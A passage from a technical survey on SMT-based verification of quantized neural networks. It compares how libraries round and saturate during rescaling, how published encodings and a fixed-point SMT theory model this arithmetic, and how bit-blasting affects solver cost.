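Here p has 64 bits, and `extract` keeps the lowest 32 bits of the result. For a = 36 the exact quotient is 14.0625, so r is 14, which represents 0.14, while the neuron's value in real arithmetic is 0.140625.

This step adds a wide multiplication to the formula. A shift by a fixed distance adds almost nothing after bit-blasting, because it only changes which bits the next operation reads. The product p becomes roughly one 64-bit addition for every 1 in the binary form of the multiplier. The multiplier 1,677,721,600 is 25·2^26 and has only three 1s, but a typical 31-bit multiplier has about sixteen. The digit classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues would need 106 of these products, one per neuron, in addition to up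 to 52,544 narrow ones. All the published encodings compared at the end of this section rescale by powers of two, so their running times can't be used to estimate how much the wide products would slow a solver.

### Saturation to eight bits

The device then adds the output's zero point and saturates the total to eight bits. With a zero point of −128, a 32-bit variable v and an 8-bit output y:

```
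(assert (= v (bvsub r (_ bv128 32))))
(assert (= y
  (ite (bvslt v (bvneg (_ bv128 32))) (_ bv128 8)
  (ite (bvsgt v (_ bv127 32)) (_ bv127 8)
       ((_ extract 7 0) v)))))
```

The 8-bit constant `(_ bv128 8)` is the bit pattern 10000000, which is −128 as a signed value. For r = 14 the output is −114. The comparisons have to use the 32-bit value. If the code extracted the low eight bits first, r = 300 would give v = 172, and the output would wrap around to −84 instead of saturating at 127.

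With these settings, the lower end of the range represents 0 and the upper end represents 2.55, so saturation already applies ReLU. Capping the output at 2 would only require changing the upper bound from 127 to 200 − 128 = 72.

### Kernels that round differently

The formula above adds half the divisor and shifts once, but much deployed code works differently. Debian's *fixedpoint.h* is a packaged copy of the arithmetic in gemmlowp, the matrix library that Jacob and colleagues used. It multiplies the accumulator by M₀ and rounds to an integer, then divides by 2^n and rounds again. For an accumulator of 16, the first step gives 12.5, which rounds to 13, and the second gives 6.5, which rounds to 7. Rounding once would give 6, because the exact quotient is 6.25.

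Implementers also disagree about how to round ties, which are values exactly halfway between two integers. Jacob and colleagues say the final shift must round ties away from zero, so that −12/8 = −1.5 becomes −2. The shift instruction available on ARM processors gives −1, and they report that the resulting upward bias can significantly reduce a network's accuracy. In an early version of ruy, another matrix library for TensorFlow Lite, Google (2020) nevertheless rounded ties upward in the second step, and the programmers wrote in a comment that the choice was not important in practice. The choice may not matter for average accuracy, but it does matter for verification. In a later version of the same file, Google (2020) removed the double rounding as unnecessary, which leaves the single rounding encoded above.

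Some kernels (the routines that compute one type of layer) leave integer arithmetic at this point. In XNNPACK, a library of fast routines for ordinary processors, Google has an 8-bit kernel that clips and rounds the accumulator as a 32-bit floating-point number. By default, floating-point hardware rounds ties to the even neighbour. The example neuron, with M = 0.390625, separates all four rules within a few steps of the input (8, 11). The results are those before the zero point is added:

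| Inputs before the zero point | Accumulator | Exact quotient | gemmlowp | Early ruy | Later ruy | Floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 11) | 36 | 14.0625 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| (8, 12) | 16 | 6.25 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| (7, 10) | 32 | 12.5 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| (6, 12) | −32 | −12.5 | −13 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

The disagreement in the last row matters only in a layer that does not clip at 0.

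The integer variants are all easy to write as bit-vector terms. For gemmlowp's two roundings with n = 1, a 32-bit variable h holds the result of the first:

```
(assert (= h ((_ extract 31 0)
  (bvashr (bvadd p (_ bv1073741824 64)) (_ bv31 64)))))
(assert (= r (bvashr
  (bvadd h (ite (bvslt h (_ bv0 32)) (_ bv0 32) (_ bv1 32)))
  (_ bv1 32))))
```

For other shift distances, the number added before the second shift is 2^(n−1), or one less if h is negative. The floating-point kernel needs a different logic because QF_BV has no floating-point operations.

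It is harder to find out which rule a device follows. In TensorFlow, a compile-time switch selects single rounding, while Android's neural-network module calls gemmlowp's two functions. In the LiteRT specification, Google gives no rounding rule for rescaling and accepts that hardware makers' implementations may not be bit-exact. According to a comment in ruy (Google, 2019), the reference code is not binding because some accelerators are better suited to rescaling in 32-bit or 16-bit floating point and others in 16-bit fixed point, so no single rule would be efficient on all of them.

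*Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports tests of whether seven operations in TensorFlow 2.21.0 round once or twice. For each operation, the user built a tiny model and ran it on an input for which one and two roundings should give different results. Fully connected layers, ordinary convolutions and averages appeared to round once, while depthwise convolutions (which filter each channel separately), addition, subtraction and multiplication appeared to round twice. The single-rounding results are unreliable because the user's Python version of the two-rounding rule rounds down where gemmlowp's C++ code truncates, which makes the first rounding one too low for every negative product. An operation that rounds twice could therefore appear to round once. The double-rounding results are safer because those outputs did not match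 the single-rounding formula, which the script computes correctly.

A single library function may round inconsistently. *Make quantization rounding consistent* (Deakin, 2024) fixed a routine that quantizes inputs in a library for ARM processors. The main loop and the loop for leftover elements had rounded differently, so the value 0.5 could become 0 or 1 depending on its position in the array. A formula that applied one rounding rule to all inputs would have been wrong for some of them.

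Compiler developers have begun to record the rounding rule explicitly. *Add support for EXT-DOUBLEROUND and EXT-INEXACTROUND* (Chong, 2025) proposes labelling each rescaling operation in TOSA, an intermediate language for neural networks, as single, double or inexact rounding. A verifier could translate single and double rounding directly, but inexact rounding would need a formula that allows several results.

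### When the accumulator overflows

In LiteRT's ranges, a weight is at most 127 in absolute value and an input minus its zero point is at most 255, so each product is at most 32,385. Ignoring the bias, a 32-bit accumulator can add about 66,000 such products before it can overflow. The digit classifier has 784 inputs, so assuming that nothing overflows is harmless for a network like this.

Narrower registers overflow sooner, so Jacob and colleagues exclude −128 as a weight value. Every product then stays below 2^14 in absolute value, and the sum of two products always fits in 16 bits.

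Suppose a very small device keeps the accumulator in eight bits. For the earlier neuron without zero points, with weights 24 and −20 and inputs (8, 11), the products are 192 and −220, and neither fits. Under wrap-around the errors cancel, as before, and the sum is the correct −28. Under saturation the products become 127 and −128, and the sum is −1. After shifting by four places and adding the bias 4, the output is 2 with wrap-around and 3 with saturation.

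Wrap-around gives the wrong result when the true sum itself does not fit. For the inputs (10, 1), the true sum is 240 − 20 = 220, and the output should be 17. Wrap-around turns the sum into −36 and the output into 1. Saturation clamps 240 to 127, so the sum is 127 − 20 = 107 and the output is 10, which is also wrong but closer.

Saturation also makes the order of the additions matter, even when every term fits. For example, the inputs (4, 5) give the products 96 and −100, and the accumulator also adds the bias of 64. If the device starts with the bias, it computes 64 + 96 = 160, saturates to 127, and then subtracts 100 to get 27. If it adds the bias last, it computes 96 − 100 = −4 and then 60, the correct sum. After the shift, the output is 1 with the bias first and 3 with the bias last.

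Eight-bit wrap-around addition is arithmetic modulo 256, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. If the bias is added first, the partial sum of 160 wraps to −96, and subtracting 100 gives −196, which wraps to 60. An encoding can therefore reorder additions if they wrap around, or if no partial sum can overflow in either order. Otherwise, a saturating sum must follow the order that the device uses, so it can't be rearranged to speed up the solver.

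Overflow can also be undefined behaviour in C and C++, as gemmlowp's programmers note of their plain additions. The compiler may then assume that overflow never happens, so neither wrap-around nor saturation is a safe model, and the verifier has to prove that no overflow occurs.

### What the published encodings model

One of the encodings uses no bit-vectors. In 2022, Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, expressed the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. Such programs have no shift operation. To round a quotient u down to an integer z, the researchers require

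u − c ≤ z ≤ u,

where the constant c is less than 1 but at least 1 − 2^−F for a shift by F places. Shifting 55 right by two places gives u = 13.75. With c = 0.75, z must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it is 13.

The encoding that Mistry and colleagues describe as exact runs on a solver that computes in floating point. They recommend c = 1 − 2^−2B, where B is the bit width, and let the solver accept any number within 10^−9 of an integer. At 8 bits, the constraint excludes the next lower integer by a margin of 2^−16, well above the tolerance. At 16 bits, the margin shrinks to 2^−32, or about 2·10^−10, and the solver could accept a result that is one too low. They note that they work with small B. Their worked examples also clip 8-bit values to the range from −256 to 255, although their formula gives −128 to 127.

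| Encoding | Scale | Rounding | Overflow | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | power of two, one format for the network | down (their text: towards zero) | accumulator wide enough | ReLU-N, cap N·2^F |
| Henzinger and colleagues | power of two, shift set per neuron | down (their text: to nearest) | accumulator wide enough | ReLU-N, cap a power of two minus one |
| Mistry and colleagues | power of two, format set per neuron | down | sum unbounded, result saturates to B bits | ReLU, none in the last layer |
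| Baranowski and colleagues | power of two | chosen by the user | chosen by the user | written by the user |
| Sena and colleagues | power of two | set by the C routines | set by the C routines | set by the C code |
| For comparison: LiteRT | any positive number, per channel for weights | to nearest, varies by kernel | 32-bit accumulator, result saturates to 8 bits | clipping to part of the 8-bit range |

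The encodings of Giacobbe and colleagues and of Henzinger and colleagues are bit-exact for a device that rescales with a plain arithmetic shift and never overflows its accumulator. Mistry and colleagues also model saturation and mixed formats, but only to within the solver's tolerance. Baranowski and colleagues and Sena and colleagues let the user choose more of the arithmetic, so their encodings are exact only if those choices match the device. As published, none of the first three encodings describes a LiteRT network. They are closer to describing networks produced by the conversion tool of Novac and colleagues, which restricts scale factors to powers of two so that a microcontroller can apply them by shifting.

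The encodings differ less from LiteRT when a layer's multiplier M is a power of two, because the layer then needs no wide multiplication. Henzinger and colleagues add the bias before the shift and round down, so adding half the divisor to every bias gives rounding to nearest with ties upward, as in the later ruy code. Giacobbe and colleagues add the bias after the shift, where half a step is no longer representable, so their formula would need an extra addition before the shift to round the same way.

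## A theory of fixed-point arithmetic for SMT solvers

A bit-vector formula encodes the rounding rule as a particular shift and the overflow rule as widths, comparisons and extractions. A reader has to reconstruct both rules from these details and work out F, which appears only as a shift distance. The theory of Baranowski and colleagues is meant to let users state the format, rounding rule and overflow rule directly in a formula and leave the translation to the solver.

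### Why a shared theory

Baranowski and colleagues objected that none of the earlier tools for fixed-point programs precisely defined its arithmetic. One method for checking control software, for example, defined fixed-point numbers as bit-vectors but did not define rounding or overflow. UppSAT, a solver that approximates floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, ignored rounding modes and added special values such as infinity. The model checker ESBMC had supported fixed-point arithmetic for years, and Cordeiro (2012) describes how it translates C programs either into bit-vectors or into linear arithmetic over integers and reals. But Baranowski and colleagues found it unclear which fixed-point operations ESBMC covered.

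*An Automatable Formal Semantics for IEEE-754 Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Brain, Tinelli and colleagues, 2015) had already turned the hardware standard for floating-point numbers into a theory for SMT solvers. In this theory, each operation computes the exact result and then rounds it to a representable number, using one of five rounding modes. The theory became part of SMT-LIB. Baranowski and colleagues observed that researchers had since developed many faster solving methods for it, and hoped that a fixed-point theory would lead to similar improvements.

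Their syntax follows the floating-point theory and ISO/IEC TR 18037, a technical report that adds fixed-point types to C. *sPyNNaker* describes software that uses one of these types, `accum`, on SpiNNaker, a computer built to simulate networks of spiking neurons. An `accum` number has a sign bit, 16 integer bits and 15 fractional bits, so B = 32 and F = 15.

### Formats, modes and operations

A sort is the SMT term for a type. The new theory has a signed sort, `(_ SFXP B F)`, and an unsigned sort, `(_ UFXP B F)`, for every B and F with B ≥ F. (B and F are tb and fb in the paper.) For example, `(_ SFXP 8 4)` runs from −8 to 7.9375 and `(_ UFXP 8 4)` from 0 to 15.9375, both in steps of 1/16. The C type `accum` corresponds to `(_ SFXP 32 15)`.

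The theory has two further sorts for rounding and overflow. RoundingMode has the values `roundUp` and `roundDown`, which round the exact result up or down to the next representable number. OverflowMode has the values `saturation` and `wrapAround`.

Addition and subtraction take an overflow mode but no rounding mode, because the sum of two multiples of 2^−F is again a multiple of 2^−F. Multiplication and division take both modes. So do conversions from a real number to a fixed-point format, whereas the conversion from fixed-point to real is exact and takes neither. The theory also has comparisons and conversions between fixed-point formats. The following code multiplies 3.25 by 2.6875:

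```
(declare-const x (_ SFXP 8 4))
(declare-const z (_ SFXP 8 4))
(assert (= x ((_ sfxp 4) (_ bv52 8))))      ; 52/16 = 3.25
(assert (= z (sfxp.mul saturation roundDown
  x ((_ sfxp 4) (_ bv43 8)))))              ; 43/16 = 2.6875
```

The term `((_ sfxp 4) (_ bv52 8))` turns the 8-bit integer 52 into a fixed-point number with four fractional bits. Both operands and the result of an arithmetic operation must have the same sort. If a formula multiplied a number with four fractional bits by one with six, the solver would reject it as a type error. In a plain bit-vector formula, the solver would accept the same mistake, and the result would be wrong by a factor of four.

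### Exact result, then rounding, then overflow

Baranowski and colleagues define the meaning of every operation over the rational numbers. An operation first computes the exact result, then rounds it to a multiple of 2^−F as if the range had no limits, and finally applies the overflow mode. The exact product of 3.25 and 2.6875 is 8.734375, or 139.75 sixteenths. The largest stored integer is 127, so the four combinations of modes give:

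| Rounding mode | Stored integer after rounding | Result with saturation | Result with wrap-around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 139 | 127/16 = 7.9375 | −117/16 = −7.3125 |
| Up | 140 | 127/16 = 7.9375 | −116/16 = −7.25 |

Wrap-around gives the wrong sign here, and the same happens on real devices. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* reports that numbers on SpiNNaker do not saturate, so a positive value that overflows becomes negative and can appear in the simulation as a false spike.

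The order of the last two steps can change the result. Baranowski and colleagues illustrate this with an unsigned format of three bits, two of them fractional, which contains the numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 1.75. Take the exact result 7.5/4 = 1.875 and round it up. This gives 8/4 = 2, which is out of range, and wrap-around then subtracts 2 and returns 0. In the opposite order, wrap-around leaves 1.875 unchanged because it is less than 2, and rounding up then produces 2, which the format cannot represent. (The paper prints the input as 7.5, but the results it states follow only from 7.5/4.)

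The order of rounding and overflow handling matters only for this combination of modes. Under saturation, clamping before or after rounding gives the same result because both ends of the range are representable. Under wrap-around with rounding down, the wrapped value is at or above the lower end of the range, and since that end is representable, rounding down cannot take the value below it.

### Rounding once per neuron

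A device running a typical quantized network adds exact products in its accumulator and rounds once. The obvious encoding of a weighted sum, with `sfxp.mul` for each product and `sfxp.add` for the total, does not match this behavior because the theory rounds every product to F fractional bits.

Rounding each product separately can give a different output from rounding their sum once. For the neuron with weights 24 and −20, bias 4 and F = 4, the stored inputs 1 and 2 give products of 24 and −40. The accumulator holds their sum, −16, which the shift reduces to −1, and adding the bias gives an output of 3. If a separate `sfxp.mul` computes each product and rounds down, 24/16 = 1.5 becomes 1 and −40/16 = −2.5 becomes −3. These add to −2, so the output is 2. With k products, separate rounding can make the sum up to k − 1 steps lower than a single shift would. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the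 difference could be 783 steps, or almost 49 in real value at F = 4, although inputs of zero add nothing to the error.

The formula can describe the device exactly if it first converts inputs and weights to a wider format with twice as many fractional bits. For this neuron, `(_ SFXP 17 8)` is wide enough. Each factor then has four trailing zeros, so the products and their sum are exact. The only rounding happens when the formula converts the sum back to four fractional bits. However, the general rule for multiplication in the wide format has to allow for a product of up to 34 bits, even though 17 would be enough here. For their own networks, Baranowski and colleagues followed Giacobbe and colleagues' approach to sums and activation functions.

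### Rounding rules the theory leaves out

The fixed-point theory has two rounding modes, compared with five in the floating-point theory. Baranowski and colleagues chose `roundUp` and `roundDown` because they are common in practice. The theory lacks rounding to nearest, which LiteRT uses, and rounding towards zero.

A formula can express both with a wider format. For rounding to nearest, it adds half an output step to the accumulator, as the bit-vector code for LiteRT did, and converts the result with `roundDown`. For rounding towards zero, the formula can choose the mode by the sign of the accumulator `a`:

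```
(ite (sfxp.lt a zero) roundUp roundDown)
```

This works because a rounding mode is a value like any other in the theory. A formula can also declare a rounding mode as an unknown for the solver to choose. In the earlier query about this neuron, the first input was fixed at 8, the second ranged from 10 to 12, and the output had to be at most 3. If the rounding mode of the rescaling step is unknown, a solver could return 10 for the second input and `roundUp` for the rounding mode, which gives an output of 4.

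If every rescaling in a network has its own unknown rounding mode, an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves the property for all mixtures of rounding up and down. This includes rounding to nearest under any rule for ties, since the result is always one of the two neighbours of the exact value. It also covers gemmlowp's double rounding, because the total error is less than one step. Such a proof would be useful for a device with an undocumented rounding rule. A counterexample would be less informative, because the device might never round in the combination it uses.

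### Translation to bit-vectors

Baranowski and colleagues give two decision procedures, methods for deciding every formula of a given kind. Each translates a fixed-point formula into a theory that existing solvers support. The first uses bit-vectors, much as a software library would implement fixed-point numbers with machine integers. It turns a number in `(_ SFXP 8 4)` into an 8-bit vector and the comparison `sfxp.lt` into the signed bit-vector comparison `bvslt`.

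For the product of 3.25 and 2.6875, the formula extends 52 and 43 to 16 bits and multiplies them, which gives 2,236. To round down, it shifts right by four places and gets 139. To round up, it adds 15 before the shift and gets 140. Wrap-around then means keeping the lowest eight bits, so a shift followed by wrap-around simply selects eight bits from the middle of the product:

```
(assert (= p (bvmul ((_ sign_extend 8) x)
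                    ((_ sign_extend 8) y))))
(assert (= z ((_ extract 11 4) p)))
```

Selecting bits adds no logic to the formula. Wrap-around addition doesn't even need bit selection, because `bvadd` on 8-bit vectors already wraps. Saturation needs an extra bit for the sum, two comparisons with the ends of the range and a choice between three results. This extra logic is small compared with the logic for a multiplication.

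Division instead scales the numerator up before dividing. To divide 3.25 by 1.5, the formula multiplies the numerator 52 by 16 and then divides by 24. The quotient is about 34.67, which becomes 34 or 35 depending on the rounding mode.

In the fixed-point theory, x/0 may be any number in the format, but the same numerator with the same modes must always give the same result. For example, 1/0 may be 5, but it cannot be 5 in one place and 6 in another with the same modes. SMT-LIB's unsigned bit-vector division by zero always returns a string of ones, so the translation instead uses an uninterpreted function, which is constrained only to give equal results for equal arguments. Each format has its own such function, which takes the numerator and the two modes as arguments.

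### Translation to real numbers

The second procedure follows the definition over the rationals more directly. Every fixed-point number becomes a real number, and comparisons and exact arithmetic carry over without change. Rounding needs SMT-LIB's conversion from reals to integers, which rounds down. To round a real v down to F fractional bits, the formula multiplies it by 2^F, converts the result to an integer and divides by 2^F. Each fixed-point variable must also be a multiple of 2^−F within the range of its format, because otherwise the solver could assign it a value that the device cannot store.

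Saturation is cheap in this translation because it only compares a real number with two constants. The sum 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 is above 7.9375, so the result is 7.9375. Wrap-around is harder. The format covers an interval of length 16, and the result has to be

11.5 − 16·j

for the integer j that brings it back into range, here j = 1 and −4.5. The procedure computes this with a remainder operation. When the sum depends on unknown inputs, the solver has to find j as well, and with wrap-around every addition contributes another unknown integer. Under saturation, additions contribute none, although multiplications still need integers for rounding.

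Division uses SMT-LIB's real-number division, which also leaves the value of x/0 unspecified but gives equal results for equal numerators. The real version therefore differs slightly from the bit-vector version when a formula divides the same number by zero twice, rounding up once and down once. The real version rounds the same unknown real number both times, so with saturation the rounded-up result can't be smaller than the rounded-down one. In the bit-vector version the two results are unrelated, so a formula that requires the rounded-up result to be smaller is satisfiable only in that version. This difference does not affect ordinary network layers, which never divide by a variable.

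### Comparing the two procedures

Baranowski and colleagues implemented both translations in pySMT, a Python library that works with many SMT solvers. They tested the implementations against each other on randomly generated formulas, then measured how fast existing solvers could decide translated formulas.

No collection of fixed-point benchmarks existed, so they made one from the floating-point problems of the annual solver competition. They kept the problems that use only basic arithmetic and removed one folder that consists mostly of simple regression tests. They turned each of the remaining 218 problems into four fixed-point problems, one for every combination of rounding and overflow mode, for a total of 872.

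The translation keeps the total number of bits and makes half of them fractional, so a 32-bit floating-point number becomes a fixed-point number with B = 32 and F = 16. A 32-bit floating-point number can be as large as 10^38, but the largest value in this fixed-point format is just below 32,768. A constant of 100,000 becomes 32,767.99998 under saturation and −31,072 under wrap-around, so the same problem can be satisfiable in one configuration and unsatisfiable in another. The benchmarks are a reasonable test of solver speed, but they are not samples of real fixed-point programs.

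Boolector, CVC4, MathSAT, Yices2 and Z3 ran on the bit-vector version, and all but Boolector also ran on the real version. Each run had a limit of 1,200 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory, and none reached the memory limit.

The solvers never gave contradictory answers, whichever translation they used. The bit-vector translation generally led to fewer timeouts and crashes, and its results were similar in all four configurations. Results for the translation to real arithmetic depended strongly on the overflow mode. Most solvers timed out more often with wrap-around than with saturation, and they tended to be slower on the problems they solved. Baranowski and colleagues attribute this to the integer conversions that wrap-around requires. They did not run a separate experiment to isolate the cause, but the explanation fits the structure of the formulas, and the rounding mode makes no comparable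 difference.

The translation to real arithmetic was still useful for some problems. Under saturation, only Yices2 solved problems that no other solver could, and it did so with both translations. Under wrap-around, the problems that only one solver could solve were all solved with the bit-vector translation, except one that Yices2 solved with the translation to reals. Several solvers run side by side therefore solved more problems than any one alone.

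These results apply only indirectly to neural networks. The benchmarks use numbers much wider than the 8-bit values of a typical quantized network, and they contain no long weighted sums. A network's accumulator is usually wide enough to hold the whole sum, so overflow matters less, and most of the integer conversions in the real-arithmetic encoding would come from rescaling. Baranowski and colleagues used only the bit-vector encoding in their network studies and solved it with Boolector.

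### A controller for balancing a pole

Both networks in the study use B = 8, F = 4 and the ReLU-7 activation function. The researchers used quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding so that the network loses little accuracy when its weights become integers.

The first network balances a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. Its four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A layer of eight neurons follows, then a single output that determines whether to push the cart left or right. The trained network reached the maximum average score of 500.

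Baranowski and colleagues wanted to know which inputs determine the decision. They divided the possible positions and angles into a grid of 64 tiles and limited the two speeds to fixed ranges. For each tile, they used the solver to check whether any input in it makes the network push left, and whether any makes it push right. If either check returns "unsatisfiable", the network always makes the same decision in that tile.

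The decision depends mainly on the angle. Whatever the cart's position, the network always moves it left when the angle is above one threshold and right when it is below another. The solver's answers cover every input in each tile, whereas a plot of sampled decisions could only suggest this pattern.

The researchers found it interesting that the pattern is not symmetric, although the task is. The input ranges in their queries may be part of the reason. They give the cart's speed a range of −0.3 to 0.3, but the pole's angular speed a range of −0.02 to 0.2. In steps of 1/16, the second range contains only 0 and three positive values, so the queries would cover only poles that are rotating in one direction or not at all. If −0.02 is a misprint for −0.2, this explanation fails and the asymmetry comes from the network.

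The controller is also small enough to check without a solver. If the inputs use the 8-bit format directly, position and angle have at most 256 values each, and the printed ranges for the two speeds contain nine and four values. That makes about 2.4 million inputs, which a network with 40 weights can process in seconds. The study's value is in showing how to query a controller region by region.

### A smaller grade predictor

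For the second study, Baranowski and colleagues repeated the gender-bias test of Giacobbe and colleagues on a smaller network, with six inputs, sixteen hidden neurons and one output. The formula again contains two copies of the network, which share the variables for every input except gender, so it needs no separate equations to make the other inputs equal. The researchers required one copy's score to exceed the other's by c points and used binary search to find the value of c at which the formula becomes unsatisfiable.

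The formula has a solution at c = 11.5, which means that for some hypothetical student, the predicted score is 11.5 points out of 100 lower if the student is female. It has no solution at c = 11.75, so the largest effect of gender on this network's prediction lies between these two values.

Giacobbe and colleagues had found a bound of 16 points at 8 bits. The two studies used different networks, so the lower figure does not mean that the fixed-point theory is more precise or that this training method is fairer.

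### Adoption

Baranowski and colleagues published the theory in June 2020. It has not become part of SMT-LIB, and the major solvers do not accept its syntax. The researchers planned to add conversions to and from floating-point numbers, and to use the theory in SMACK, a program verifier, to check existing fixed-point libraries. The publication list of one of the researchers, Rakamarić (2025), includes several later conference papers on floating-point arithmetic but none that continues the fixed-point theory. A small module for a Python proof assistant, *kdrag.theories.fixed*, cites the paper and defines a fixed-point sort and its conversion to real numbers, but none of the rounding or overflow modes.

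Fixed-point problems still reach solvers in other forms. SMT-LIB's public benchmark library contains an overflow check from SPARK, a verification system for the Ada language, which has built-in fixed-point types. The library lists this check, *fixed_arithmetic_lemmas* (2020), under a logic that includes non-linear integer and real arithmetic. It also contains a fixed-point test from the Move Prover, a verifier for smart contracts, and lists this test, *fixed_point_arithm.smt2* (2020), under non-linear integer arithmetic. To bound the numerical errors of fixed-point programs, Simić, Bemporad and colleagues (2022) transform the program so that checking whether an error can exceed a given size becomes checking whether the new program can reach a certain state.

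The floating-point theory, by contrast, had its own division in the solver competition by 2015. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_FP division* list 34,413 problems, of which Z3 solved all but three, in about a quarter of a second each on average. The division was still running when the fixed-point paper appeared. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_FP division in the Single Query Track* (2020), the solver Bitwuzla solved 233 of 270 problems. Bitwuzla and cvc5, the successor of CVC4, share a library that translates floating-point operations into bit-vectors.

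One likely reason for the difference is that floating-point hardware had a common standard long before the logical theory existed. Brain and colleagues remark that a formal theory would have been prohibitively complex when every manufacturer had its own format. Now one theory describes almost all processors because they follow the same standard. Fixed-point arithmetic still has no such common standard. The C report defines some types, but neural-network libraries choose their own scales and rounding rules, and the theory lacks the most common rounding rule among them.

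Built-in support would also save less work for fixed-point arithmetic than it does for floating-point. A correct translation of floating-point addition into bit-vectors has to handle exponents, infinities and several kinds of rounding, and few tool builders would want to write one themselves. The fixed-point translation takes a few lines. SMT-LIB has made those lines easier to write by adding overflow predicates to its bit-vector theory in 2023 and conversions between bit-vectors and integers in 2024, according to the update history kept by Barrett and colleagues.

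## How solvers decide the formula, and why the order of additions matters

A QF_BV solver receives the same kind of formula whether someone wrote the bit-vector terms by hand or a program translated them from fixed-point notation. The solver first simplifies the formula, then usually turns the rest into a Boolean circuit and searches for a solution with a SAT solver. The grouping of the additions does not affect the solutions, but in the first large experiment on quantized networks it determined whether the solver finished.

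### Rewriting and local search

Rewriting replaces terms with simpler ones that have the same value. In the earlier query about the neuron with weights 24 and −20, the first input was fixed at 8. The solver can replace 24·8 with 192, so the weighted sum becomes 192 − 20·x₂. A robustness query offers fewer chances for this because every pixel may vary.

Some solvers also try local search, which starts with a guess for every variable and changes it step by step until the formula is true. Like gradient descent, local search can find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists. To prove that an image is robust, the solver needs a complete procedure, which for bit-vectors is usually bit-blasting.

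### From bit-vectors to gates

Bit-blasting gives every bit of every bit-vector its own Boolean variable and replaces each operation with a circuit of logic gates. The circuit for addition works like addition on paper. At each position it adds two bits, a and b, and the carry c from the position to the right:

sum bit = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

carry out = (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ⊕ b))

The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or", and a ⊕ b is true when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Both lines use a ⊕ b, so five gates are enough. Circuit designers call this unit a full adder. Four of them in a chain compute 6 + 3, or 0110 + 0011:

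| Position | a | b | Carry in | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum bits are 1001, which is 9. SAT solvers take their input as clauses, each a list of conditions joined by "or". The gate z = a ∧ b becomes three clauses: "not z, or a", "not z, or b" and "z, or not a, or not b". An "or" gate also needs three clauses and an exclusive "or" needs four, so a full adder adds five variables and 17 clauses.

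Multiplying two unknown 8-bit numbers takes 64 AND gates and seven additions. Multiplying by a known weight takes far fewer gates, because it needs only additions and shifts, and shifts use no gates. For a positive weight, the number of additions is one less than the number of 1s in the weight's binary form.

Multiplying by a negative weight can take more additions. The number 20 has two 1s in binary, but −20 in 17 bits is 11111111111101100, which has fourteen. A circuit that adds one shifted copy of x for each 1 needs thirteen additions, whereas computing 20·x and subtracting it needs one addition and one subtraction. This is a likely reason the solver in *Neural Model Checking* slowed down on negative numbers until the researchers separated the positive and negative weights.

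These rules give a rough size for a neuron with 784 inputs in the first layer of an 8-bit digit classifier. If the weights were random, their absolute values would have 3.5 ones in binary on average, so each product would need about 2.5 additions. Each of these additions sums shifted copies of an 8-bit pixel and uses about eight full adders. The accumulator has 26 bits.

| Part of the neuron | Additions | Full adders per addition | Gates |
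|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1,960 | 8 | 78,400 |
| Sum of the products | 783 | 26 | 101,790 |
| Bias and clipping | a few | 26 | a few hundred |

The total is about 180,000 gates per neuron, or about 11.5 million gates and 39 million clauses for the 64 neurons of the first hidden layer. The real numbers are probably much lower because trained weights tend to be small. With F = 4, for instance, rounding to nearest turns every weight smaller than 1/32 in absolute value into zero, so its multiplication needs no gates.

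Formulas of this size are within reach. *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions*, by Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar, calls bit-blasting surprisingly efficient in practice, mainly because current SAT solvers can usually handle complex formulas over millions of variables. Such a solver assigns a trial value to one variable and derives what follows. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which trial values were responsible, adds a clause that excludes that combination, and continues. If the solver derives a contradiction that depends on no trial values, the formula is unsatisfiable.

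### Inequalities after bit-blasting

Linear inequalities are easy to reason about over the reals but harder once the numbers are split into bits. Suppose p and q are unsigned two-bit numbers, so each is at most 3, and a formula includes the constraint p + q ≥ 7. Over the reals, adding p ≤ 3 and q ≤ 3 gives p + q ≤ 6, which contradicts the constraint in one step. Linear programming solvers combine thousands of inequalities in this way.

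After bit-blasting, the solver has the bits p₁p₀ and q₁q₀ and three sum bits. The sum bits must all be 1. The lowest sum bit requires exactly one of p₀ and q₀ to be 1, without determining which. The solver tries p₀ = 1, which forces q₀ = 0, so no carry reaches the next position. The top sum bit now requires p₁ and q₁ both to be 1, while the middle sum bit requires them to differ. The solver learns from this contradiction that the lowest position must produce a carry. But a carry requires p₀ = q₀ = 1, which makes the lowest sum bit 0, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

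This example needed only one trial value, but in a sum of 784 products every addition has its own carries, and a simple upper bound on the total becomes many constraints on individual bits. The formula no longer contains the original inequality, so the solver has to derive its consequences clause by clause.

Even a narrow range of values may not fix any bits. A pixel with grey level 128 that can change by one level can be 127, 128 or 129. In binary these are 01111111, 10000000 and 10000001, and no bit is the same in all three. The accumulator has the same problem around zero, exactly where ReLU changes its behaviour, because −1 is all 1s in binary and 0 is all 0s.

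In return, rounding down adds no gates after bit-blasting, and clipping needs only a comparison and a few gates per bit. By contrast, Baranowski and colleagues' translation to real numbers needs an integer variable for every rounding step.

### Linear and balanced sums

A formula that adds one product at a time, as a device's accumulator does, has a linear layout. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into two equal halves, split each half again, and so on, which gives a balanced layout. For four products p1 to p4, the two versions are:

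```
; linear
(bvadd (bvadd (bvadd p1 p2) p3) p4)

; balanced
(bvadd (bvadd p1 p2) (bvadd p3 p4))
```

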